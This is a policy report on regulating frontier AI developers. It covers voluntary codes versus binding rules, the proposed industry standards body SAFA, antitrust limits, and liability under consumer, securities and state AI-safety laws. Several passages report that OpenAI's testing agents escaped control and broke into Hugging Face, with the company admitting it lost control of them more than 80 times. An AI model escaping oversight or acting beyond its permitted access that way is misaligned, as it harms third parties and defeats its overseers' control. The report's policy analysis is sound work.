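In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, a criminal tricks someone into sending money, for example by pretending to be their bank. Because the victim made the payment, British banks long had no general duty to return the money. In May 2019 a group of banks adopted the Contingent Reimbursement Model Code, which committed them to refunding customers who had taken reasonable care. An industry-funded body, the Lending Standards Board, oversaw the code.

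The UK's public regulator, the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), did not enforce the code, but it could direct payment firms to hand over and publish data. In October 2023 it began publishing figures on the 14 largest banking groups, naming each bank. The figures measured the promised behaviour, so anyone could compare it between companies and over time. The other four cases lack such a measure.

Refund rates varied widely between banks. In 2023 TSB refunded 88% of the money its customers lost, Nationwide 87% and HSBC 76%, while Monzo refunded 17%, Danske Bank 13% and AIB 9% (Duncan, 2024). Neither TSB nor Monzo had signed the code, but TSB had its own refund guarantee, so a bank could treat victims well without signing.

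The PSR's *APP scams performance report* (2024) put refunds at 67% of losses for all banks and 68% for members of the code. These figures could be close even if membership made a large difference, because the biggest banks were members and dominate the total. In its first report, the PSR had found that most members refunded more than other banks did, but that several performed poorly. It called the code an important first step that had not led to consistent performance. Customers choosing a bank had no easy way to know how well it performed. In 2023, customers reported 252,626 scams with losses of almost £341 million, and the PSR observed that a victim's chance of a refund still depended largely on who they banked with.

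On 7 October 2024 a compulsory rule replaced the code. All payment firms in scope must now refund eligible victims, and the sending and receiving banks share the cost.

| Period | Arrangement | Share of losses refunded |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Voluntary code | 61% |
| 2023 | Voluntary code; PSR publishes named results from October | 67% |
| January to June 2024 | Voluntary code, with named results | 60% |
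| October 2024 to September 2025 | Compulsory rule | 88% |

Plenitude's *Final APP Scam Performance Data Released by PSR* (2026) gives the figure for early 2024. By then the PSR had named the banks with the lowest refunds, but the overall refund rate still fell back to about its level two years earlier, which suggests that publicity alone may not be enough.

Refunds under the compulsory rule were also fairly quick. PSR's *One year on impact of APP reimbursement on victims* reports that firms resolved 84% of claims within five business days and 97% within 35 days, and that they returned £112 million. The Independent's *£173m returned to APP fraud victims in first year* puts the total at £173 million by the end of September 2025, with the refund rate still at 88%.

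The rise from 60% to 88% probably overstates the improvement. The new figure covers claims under the rule, which has its own eligibility conditions, and The Independent warns against comparing it directly with older statistics. The industry body UK Finance reported a rate of 65% on personal accounts for 2024. But a difference of more than 20 percentage points is too large to attribute only to a change of definition, especially since the earlier rate had stayed between 60% and 67% for two and a half years.

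An independent evaluation by the consultancy Frontier Economics, which the PSR published in July 2026, found that the refund policies brought net benefits and reduced fraud losses in their first year. Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) puts the fall at £73m. These results count against the worry that compulsory refunds would encourage fraud by making customers careless. Banks that pay for fraud also have a stronger reason to prevent it. But losses were already falling before the rule existed, by 12% in 2023 and by a further 18% in the first half of 2024.

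### What went with better compliance

The table sets the regulators' powers beside the best available evidence of what companies did. The UK has two rows because its arrangement changed.

| Case | Could the regulator demand information? | What followed a breach of the code? | Was there a binding rule to fall back on? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, FCAC | Yes | A finding that does not name the firm; a fine only for breaking a later agreement | For card networks, if the government chose to use it | Firms put the problem right after the published findings; no separate compliance rate for codes |
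| Australia, ACMA | No | Removal by the industry association | No; the bill failed | Patchy data and modest improvement; X stopped cooperating |
| Australia, eSafety | Yes | Injunctions and daily fines | Yes; the regulator could write it | Industry strengthened its second set of drafts; no overall compliance rate |
| EU, disinformation code | Yes, from large platforms under the DSA | A weaker defence under the DSA | Yes; the legal duty applied to all large platforms | All major platforms except X accepted audits; little evidence yet on conduct |
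| UK, voluntary code | Yes, from the largest banks | Publication of poor results, with names | Not until October 2024 | 60% to 67% of losses refunded, with wide differences between banks |
| UK, compulsory rule | Yes | Enforcement by the PSR | The rule was itself binding | 88% of losses refunded |

The codes with better results had a regulator that could demand information and a binding rule that was either in force or close enough for companies to take seriously. Fewer of them had large fines for breaking the code itself. The Canadian firms corrected their conduct without such fines, and the EU platforms accepted audits although they could not be fined directly for breaking the code.

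The five cases differ too much to show that those features caused the results. A refund is a sum of money, while disinformation is hard to define, so "better compliance" means something different in each row. Parliaments also tend to grant strong powers where most people agree about the harm, and companies may behave better on those subjects regardless of the regulator's powers. For example, nearly everyone wants child abuse material removed from the internet, but Australians disagreed about misinformation, which helps explain both why ACMA's bill failed and why platforms resisted the regulator's requests.

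Comparing the two Australian regulators is somewhat fairer, because they worked in the same country at the same time and dealt with several of the same companies, including Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The regulator that could replace a code obtained stronger drafts, while the one that could only report was still asking for consistent data. Their subject matter still differed, as described above.

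The UK evidence for a causal effect is the strongest because it covers the same industry before and after the change. But the rule made refunds compulsory, extended them to firms that had never joined the code and split the cost between two banks, all at the same time. It is not clear from the 88% figure which of these mattered most, or whether a voluntary code with heavy fines for its members would have worked as well.

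A more practical difficulty in applying the result to frontier AI is that a skipped safety test causes no direct financial loss to anyone outside the developer. A scam victim knows the money has gone and can ask for it back, so each broken promise tends to produce a claim that can be counted. The Canadian bank account is a closer parallel, because no customer complained and the agency found the breach only by checking prices itself. A regulator for AI codes would also have to look for breaches itself, and it would need something comparable to count, such as the share of model releases for which the developer completed its promised tests beforehand.

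## Should the industry run its own regulator under government supervision?

The regulators that got the best results from voluntary codes could demand information and had a binding rule to fall back on. The United States has no such regulator for frontier AI. In July 2026 the head of one leading developer proposed that the industry fund one under federal supervision. By September three developers were planning a similar body without government involvement.

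### The American proposals of 2026

The companies had practical reasons to want a regulator. In June, US export controls led Anthropic to temporarily disable its two best models, and OpenAI significantly changed a model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies thought the government had overreacted, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). A standing body with known procedures would at least be more predictable.

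Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, published his plan on 14 July. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body that would work roughly as follows:

1. The body picks a set of benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability, and sets thresholds on them. Any developer whose model passes the thresholds counts as a "Frontier Lab", whatever its country. Everyone else is exempt.
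2. Frontier Labs voluntarily share each new model up to 30 days before release. The body tests it for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception. Federal agencies and national laboratories help with the tests that bear on national security.
3. The body initially designs its tests with the developers. Later it writes secret ones, so that nobody can train a model to pass them.
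4. Once the tests have proved reliable, a model has to pass them before its developer can release it in the United States.

The industry would provide most of the money. If the risks became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown in development.

"Up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a developer that handed over its model two days before launch would still comply with the wording. Hassabis doesn't say who would decide that the tests were reliable enough to become compulsory, or by when. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who now runs a safety research organisation, accepted the pragmatic case for starting voluntarily but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system (Kahn, 2026, *A FINRA for AI?*).

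The plan won support from people who seldom agree. Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella endorsed it, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who usually opposes technology regulation, preferred it to direct government regulation. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that Hassabis, Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei all wanted outside testing before release and a body that could limit access to systems it judged too dangerous.

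Within days, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration was considering something similar. According to the version in Claims Journal, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. Wall Street firms worried about AI-assisted hacking would have helped set the standards. The plan did not specify what the tests would be, who would pay for them or what the SEC would do.

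The administration then circulated a draft executive order calling for a self-regulatory organisation, but the order had stalled by August (The Information, *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*). Accounts of the reason differ slightly. Stan (2026) writes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the draft lacked support inside the administration. 李's Chinese-language account, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, points to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. It adds that the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

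OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google to create an AI standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

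SAFA would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, specify how developers should carry out their existing voluntary commitments, and accredit auditors. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself, how it would share that work with CAISI, or who could join. According to 李, the group did not expect to cover Meta or most developers of open models in the first round. Stan notes that nobody had set out SAFA's enforcement powers.

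Federal policy now runs through Jay Clayton's task force, the Super Intelligence Force. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), it is supposed to consult consumers, religious organisations and infrastructure providers as well as AI companies. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that at its first meeting, on 16 October, the task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The task force's 120-day clock runs out in mid-February 2027. *美国人工智能事务主管：负责任开发AI的建议将很快发布* (杨) reports that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission heads one of its three committees, which deals with enforcement and accountability. It also reports that Clayton promised recommendations soon but gave no date.

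Clayton may be friendlier to a self-regulator than the White House was in August. He used to chair the SEC, which supervises the body that Hassabis took as his model. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, predicts in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that Clayton will give the industry "an implicit green light" and then consider whether the government needs new powers over the result. Hassabis wanted the government-supervised body running "before year-end", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), but it is still a proposal.

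### How FINRA works

Hassabis takes the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as his model. It oversees the firms that buy and sell shares and bonds for American customers, and is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees. FINRA writes and enforces rules, watches daily trading for manipulation, licenses people who work in the industry and resolves disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026).

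FINRA's power comes from the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which requires nearly every firm that trades securities with the public to belong to a registered association. FINRA is the only one. It examines each member at least once every four years, and riskier firms more often. It can demand documents and testimony, and anyone who refuses can lose the right to work in the industry. It can fine, suspend or expel members that break its rules. A broker that FINRA expels has to stop dealing with the public, whereas X carried on as before when an industry association expelled it from Australia's disinformation code.

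FINRA in turn answers to the SEC. It must file its rules with the SEC, which publishes most of them for comment before deciding whether to approve them, and can also rewrite them. A firm punished by FINRA can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast-track procedure before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. An AI body that could keep a model off the American market would probably face the same objection, so a public authority would need to make the final decision.

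Kahn writes that only the SEC has explicit authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations, which would explain its place in the Treasury plan, but Congress has created similar arrangements elsewhere. Since 2005, federal law has provided for an industry-funded body, overseen by the federal energy regulator, that sets and enforces reliability standards for the electricity grid. In each case, though, Congress legislated first. The SEC's statute covers securities, so an executive order alone could hardly oblige AI developers to join such a body.

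FINRA's critics say that it is too gentle with the firms that pay for it. Senator Elizabeth Warren has made this complaint repeatedly. Brad Bennett, who used to run FINRA's enforcement, said that some large brokers find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than complying. In the first year that FINRA could label high-risk brokers as "restricted", it labelled none. SLCG Economic Consulting found at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label, although SLCG isn't neutral, because it advises firms that work on securities litigation. All of these criticisms appear in Kahn.

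They show that a self-regulator may leave strong powers unused, but they don't show that a government agency would do better. In 2009 the SEC's inspector general found that the agency had repeatedly received credible warnings about Bernard Madoff's investment fraud but failed to uncover it.

### Nuclear power: inspection by peers

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island, and all of them belong to it. Roughly every two years, a team that includes staff from other companies' plants spends about two weeks watching how a plant runs, and INPO then rates the plant from 1 to 5. The chief executives see how their plants compare with everyone else's. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the ratings when setting premiums.

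According to Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), competitors' opinions carried such weight because the companies believed that another serious accident anywhere could close the whole industry, so each had a stake in the safety of the worst-run plant. But peer pressure had limits, as INPO found when it criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the public regulator, shut the plant down after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a damning assessment, and the company's top executives soon left. INPO understood the plant's problems well, but the owner took its criticism seriously only after the NRC had acted.

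Unplanned automatic shutdowns at nuclear plants fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by 2000. INPO was only partly responsible for this improvement, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and operators had strong financial reasons to keep their plants running.

INPO's reports are confidential, which probably makes operators more candid with inspectors, but it also means the public can't see them. When a campaign group asked for INPO reports that the NRC held, a federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the NRC could keep them secret.

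Having companies inspect each other would be harder in AI. In 1979 most American power companies had regional monopolies, so an inspector from another company had little to gain from what he saw. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inside Anthropic would learn things that are very valuable to OpenAI. AI companies also have less fear of suffering for each other's failures. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, its rivals kept selling theirs.

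### Responsible Care: a code without sanctions

The chemical industry's programme, Responsible Care, provides better statistical evidence. The American industry association adopted it in 1988, four years after a leak from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Members had to follow codes on pollution, plant safety and other matters, but for about the first decade the programme did not require independent checks on whether they complied.

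*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) used the government's register of toxic emissions to follow about 3,600 plants from 1987 to 1996. It compared each plant's emissions, weighted by toxicity, with those expected of a plant of its size and type. Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to join Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members.

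Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) reached a similar conclusion in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They used statistical methods to account for the fact that companies that joined the programme may have differed from the rest to begin with. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average relative to comparable plants outside the programme. This is a large difference, given that pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year.

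The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. In their study of nearly 3,000 plants, *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), they estimated that Responsible Care reduced accidents by about 69%, or three a year for every 100 plants.

A likely explanation is that companies themselves gain more from learning to prevent explosions than from cutting routine emissions. An explosion destroys the company's own plant, injures its staff and embarrasses the whole industry. Most of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people, while the company pays to reduce them. The studies did not test this explanation directly, but it fits the White House commitments, where companies did best on promises that also helped to sell their products. For AI, it suggests that an unsupervised body might help protect model weights, since every developer wants to prevent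 the theft of its own, but would be less likely to make anyone delay a profitable release.

| Body | What a firm loses by staying out | Who checks conduct | Public authority behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | The right to deal with the public | FINRA's own examiners | The SEC approves rules and hears appeals |
| INPO | Standing with other operators and the insurer | INPO staff and engineers from other plants | The NRC licenses plants and can close them |
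| Responsible Care, before independent certification | Membership of the trade association | The companies themselves | General environmental and safety regulators; none for the code |
| SAFA, as planned | Undecided | Outside auditors; perhaps SAFA | None |

SAFA as planned is more like early Responsible Care than like FINRA, although accredited auditors would be a real improvement on companies checking themselves.

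### Who pays and who decides

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy accept in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that a body modeled on FINRA could be reasonable. They identify five issues its designers would have to settle: independence, national security, legitimacy, access and talent, and measurement.

Industry funding of a regulator has been compared with the funding of credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Companies that sold bonds paid the agencies for ratings and could switch agencies if they disliked the result. FINRA avoids the worst of this problem because brokers can't choose another regulator. It also requires its board to have more public members than industry members, though critics worry that public members can develop conflicts of interest too. Hassabis's proposed board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source AI, but he doesn't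 promise them a majority.

An AI body would also depend more on each member's fees than FINRA does. FINRA has more than 3,000 members and could keep operating if any one of them left. If three developers funded SAFA equally, each could remove a third of its budget by leaving. Compulsory fees, like those Canada's banks pay to fund their regulator, would solve this but would require a law.

Hassabis favors industry funding because testing frontier models takes expensive computers and people whom the developers would otherwise hire. Nguyen and colleagues would have developers pay for shared testing tools, but would use only neutral money to pay for deciding what "safe" and "tested" mean. Separate public-interest institutions would carry out the evaluations. This is a stronger protection than rules about who sits on a board, but Nguyen and colleagues don't say where the neutral money would come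 from. Congress or a few foundations are the obvious candidates.

Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, makes a broader objection in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...* (2026), written for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank. He accepts that self-regulatory organisations could be a piece of AI regulation, "but never the entire thing". He worries about locking in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the federal communications regulator, makes a similar argument in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*.

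Defenders of the original proposal can accept most of this. FINRA is only one part of a system that includes the SEC, the securities laws and the courts, and Hassabis asked for federal oversight and an eventual legal requirement. Steele's criticism is much stronger against SAFA, which would start without any of these. The defenders' best reply on that point is Kahn's practical conclusion that a FINRA-style body may not be the best model but "might be the closest thing we are going to get" from the current administration. That is a good reason to build SAFA, but it gives the companies no reason to accept supervision later if the unsupervised version suits them.

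Established companies could also use the standards against competitors. 李 reports that some people in the industry fear SAFA's rules would become a barrier to entry, particularly for open-source developers. Hassabis tries to prevent this by exempting any model below the frontier. But the exemption protects a start-up only until its models are good enough to compete, and then a body funded by its rivals would test them.

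### Secrets, allies and access

A FINRA examination might uncover fraud, but a body that tests frontier models could discover that one of them can break into a power grid. It would also have early access to every leading developer's models. Nguyen and colleagues warn that these findings and this access would make it one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. If intelligence agencies took over the body to protect it, the public would learn little about its work. Nguyen and colleagues recommend deciding before the first test what the body will publish, what it will tell only the developer, and what it will classify.

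Secrecy makes it harder for an industry-run regulator to gain legitimacy. Governments in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo may not trust an American body funded by American companies, especially if they can't see its evidence. The American public may not trust it either if it tests for hacking and biological weapons but ignores privacy and jobs. In a later Council on Foreign Relations article, Nguyen proposes letting hospitals, banks and public-interest groups join alongside the developers. If the developers rejected their advice on a standard, these members could say so publicly or take the matter to a government overseer, though the present plan for SAFA doesn't include one.

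Access may be the most important of the five matters, because the rest of the body's work depends on it. Outside testers currently see only what each company chooses to show them, one release at a time and under confidentiality agreements. FINRA can demand documents because its members are legally required to belong. SAFA could get a similar right through contracts, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest multi-year agreements that combine funding with access, so that a company can't quietly withdraw either. The agreements would also cover models that a company uses internally but hasn't released. Hassabis's review begins shortly before release, so it could miss months of internal use, and the Hugging Face break-in happened during a test.

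Even with full access, the body would need people who can interpret what they see, and most such people work or have worked for the developers. Paul Christiano, whom the working group considered as a scientific adviser, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and also advises CAISI, according to 李, who cautions that the group had not approached everyone on its list. It would take years to make testing a profession rather than a step towards a job at a developer, which Nguyen and colleagues want to do through scholarships, stable careers and conflict-of-interest rules.

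The difficulty of measuring safety could delay the whole plan. A regulator can check whether a broker kept its customers' money separate, but researchers don't agree on how to show that a model is safe. Benchmarks quickly become too easy for new models, and a developer may change a model after it passes. Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose certifying a company's testing and monitoring processes instead of individual models, and describing early results as provisional.

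Hassabis would make the tests compulsory once they are "effective and robust", but if the science is as immature as Nguyen and colleagues believe, the voluntary stage could last a long time. Congress could avoid the wait by making some duties compulsory at the start, such as submitting the model and keeping records of tests, and not setting a pass mark until the tests are good enough to justify one.

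### Why competition law matters

Competitors that agree to limit what they sell may break the law even if they mean well. The Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that joint testing and information sharing could reduce catastrophic risks, but that fear of the competition authorities may deter developers from even clearly beneficial cooperation.

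The legal risk depends on what the developers agree to do. If they share a method for testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, each remains free to decide what to sell. If they agree that nobody will release a more capable model before the summer, they are restricting supply, and customers lose the better product. The coordinated slowdown in Hassabis's plan would restrict supply in the same way if the companies arranged it themselves.

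Good intentions are not a reliable defence against an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap work led to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Setting a safety standard can also be unlawful if companies use the process to exclude a rival. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a standards meeting with new members to vote down a plastic alternative, and the Court held that they could be liable.

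Government supervision can protect an industry regulator from antitrust liability if the government has the power to review the regulator's decisions and uses it. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange, which regulates its own members, had ordered them to cut their direct telephone lines to a Texas dealer without giving him a hearing. The SEC had no power to review that decision, and the Supreme Court let the dealer sue. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the exchange had fixed its members' commissions, which would normally be a clear antitrust violation. The SEC had the power to review those rates and had been using it, and the Court found the exchange immune.

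Encouragement from the White House is not supervision of this kind. The Joint Commitment encourages its signatories to meet regularly and set standards, but in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940) the Supreme Court held that officials' knowledge or approval of oil companies' scheme did not give the companies antitrust immunity, because Congress had not authorised the scheme. The Justice Department could promise not to prosecute SAFA's founders, but customers, competitors and state governments could still sue them, and private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses.

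SAFA's planned work on incident reports, test methods and auditors therefore carries fairly little legal risk, as long as outsiders get a fair hearing. An agreement to hold back a dangerous model carries much more, although it might prevent the most harm. Congress could remove most of that risk within the United States by giving a public authority the power to approve such limits and order developers to follow them. A developer that delayed a release under such an order would be obeying a law that also bound its rivals.

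## Can a developer already be punished for breaking its own promise?

A developer that breaks a safety promise can end up in court, even though Congress has not legislated and the three developers planning an industry standards body want to start it without government oversight. Consumer and securities law penalise some misleading statements. California has made large developers' safety frameworks binding, and a similar New York law takes effect in January 2027. A developer can also bind itself by contract.

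Two sample promises show how far each route reaches: a vague one, "we have appropriate safeguards", and a measurable one, "we rate each new model for four kinds of risk, on a scale from one to three". The second is close to what OpenAI promised in May 2026.

### Consumer protection law

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act forbids deceptive practices in commerce. Under a policy statement the FTC adopted in 1983, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers on a point that matters to their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended to mislead anyone. It presumes that explicit claims and claims about safety matter to consumers.

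The FTC has used this law against companies that misrepresented their compliance with voluntary privacy codes. Under the Safe Harbor programme, American companies could receive personal data from Europe if they certified that they followed a set of privacy principles. In 2014 twelve companies settled charges that they had kept claiming to be certified after their certification lapsed. Those cases needed little investigation, because anyone could check the list of members.

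The FTC's cases against Google concerned conduct as well as membership. It alleged in 2011 that Google had broken the Safe Harbor principles when it used Gmail users' data to launch a social network. Google paid no fine but accepted a 20-year order not to misrepresent its privacy practices or its compliance with privacy programmes. The following year, the FTC alleged that Google had tracked users of Apple's Safari browser after telling them it would not, and had misrepresented its compliance with an advertising association's code. Google paid $22.5 million for breaking the order.

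The FTC normally cannot fine a company for a first deception under Section 5. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court also ended the agency's most common way of recovering consumers' money. A developer that falsely claimed to have tested a model would therefore probably receive an order first, and risk a fine only if it misled people again.

European law deals with codes more directly. Article 6(2)(b) of the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (2005) covers a company that breaks a code it has undertaken to follow. It applies only if the commitment "is not aspirational but is firm and is capable of being verified". The company must also have told consumers that the code binds it, and the breach must be likely to affect a consumer's decision, such as whether to subscribe. The directive always prohibits a company from falsely claiming to have signed a code.

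National authorities enforce the directive. When they act together against an infringement in several countries, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the company's turnover in those countries. But the directive protects only consumers, so it would not cover a promise made solely to business customers. A single company's safety framework may also not count as a "code", because the directive defines a code as rules that "traders", in the plural, undertake to follow. The Seoul commitments fit that definition better.

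American states have their own consumer laws, and California is now using one against a frontier developer. In November 2026 its Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites public nuisance law and the state's unfair competition law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. Bonta says the company instead broke its own internal policies and missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. No court has ruled on these allegations.

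The case also suggests that a legal power to demand records may not be enough to get them quickly. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Bonta's accusation that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages. The company did tell his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the complaint.

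### What developers tell investors

Securities law matters more when a developer sells shares to the public. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic is preparing to do this. A developer that sells shares to the public must file a registration statement, which includes the prospectus. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes the developer liable if that document contains an untrue or misleading statement about something material, meaning something a reasonable investor would consider important. Buyers don't have to prove that the developer knew the statement was wrong.

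For statements outside the prospectus, investors mostly sue under the SEC's Rule 10b-5, which also covers private share sales. They must prove that the company lied or was reckless, that they relied on the statement and that it caused their loss. The SEC can bring a case without showing that anyone relied on the statement or lost money. In 2024 it fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for exaggerating their use of AI.

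Courts are lenient about statements of aspiration. Investors sued Hewlett-Packard after its chief executive broke the code of ethics the company had promoted. In 2017 the federal appeals court that covers California held that the code was aspirational, and that promoting it did not amount to claiming that everyone followed it.

Investors have a better chance of suing successfully when a company's safety claims are specific. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a federal court let BP's shareholders pursue a claim that the company had misdescribed where its safety system applied. But in *Ludlow v. BP* (2015), an appeals court refused to let people who had bought shares before the spill sue as a group, because their method of calculating damages would have compensated buyers who might have bought the shares even if they had known the risk.

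A skipped test would be hard to litigate in the same way unless it led to an accident or scandal that lowered the share price. Even then, any damages would go to shareholders, not to the people the model harmed.

### California and New York

A developer can violate California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) even if no customer was deceived and no investor lost money. The law, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), has been in force since 1 January 2026 and applies to developers that have trained or started training a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

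The Act requires a large developer to publish a safety framework, called a "frontier AI framework", and comply with it. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights and risks from models the developer uses internally. When the developer releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of the risk assessments it made under the framework and their results.

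The Act forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty, up to $1 million per violation.

The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, alleges that OpenAI has already broken the law at least three times. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes the dispute. In its May 2026 framework, OpenAI said it would assign each new model a risk tier for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Its main releases in June, July and September had none of these tiers.

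OpenAI says it is "confident" that it has complied. It published evaluations under its older Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach, but according to the Midas Project, that framework has no assessment for loss of control. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, but SB 53 would then appear to require it to publish a summary of the results. If it never assigned them, it broke its newer framework. The missing ratings are therefore hard to defend unless OpenAI can show that the newer framework should be read differently.

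SB 53 is less useful where the harm doesn't fit its definitions. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports the state's view that the Hugging Face break-in fell below the threshold for an incident report. Under the Act, losing control of a model is a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. A developer must still follow its framework when a failure falls outside these definitions, but it doesn't have to report the failure to the state, even if it is serious.

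New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and a heavily amended version on 27 March 2026. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amendments copied California's framework requirements and removed both a mandatory annual audit and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

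| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Large developer | More than $500 million in annual revenue | Same |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
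| Who enforces | Attorney General | Attorney General and a new office in the Department of Financial Services |

New York's new office has stronger administrative powers than California's agency. It can write detailed rules, and large developers must file a disclosure statement and pay a fee before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The office and the Attorney General will each enforce parts of the Act, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Another firm, Fisher Phillips, says individuals cannot sue under the Act.

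In both states, someone first has to discover that a developer has ignored its framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California's law has no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves the Attorney General dependent on the media, whistleblowers and suspicion. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff, explain that employees in California are legally protected from retaliation if they report a violation of a published safety policy to the government.

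*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is more favourable to SB 53, which it describes as a way to gather evidence while the technology is changing too quickly for detailed rules. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and public bodies check their claims. But the report also says that California needs a stronger system of evaluation and better information about serious incidents. It leaves the state to decide how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort the incident reports it receives. Several contributors have since taken jobs with interested parties, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the California agency that receives those reports, so the report's support for the approach does not come from complete outsiders. Still, it identifies largely the same gaps as the critics do, and California has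 so far done more to require disclosure than to check what companies disclose.

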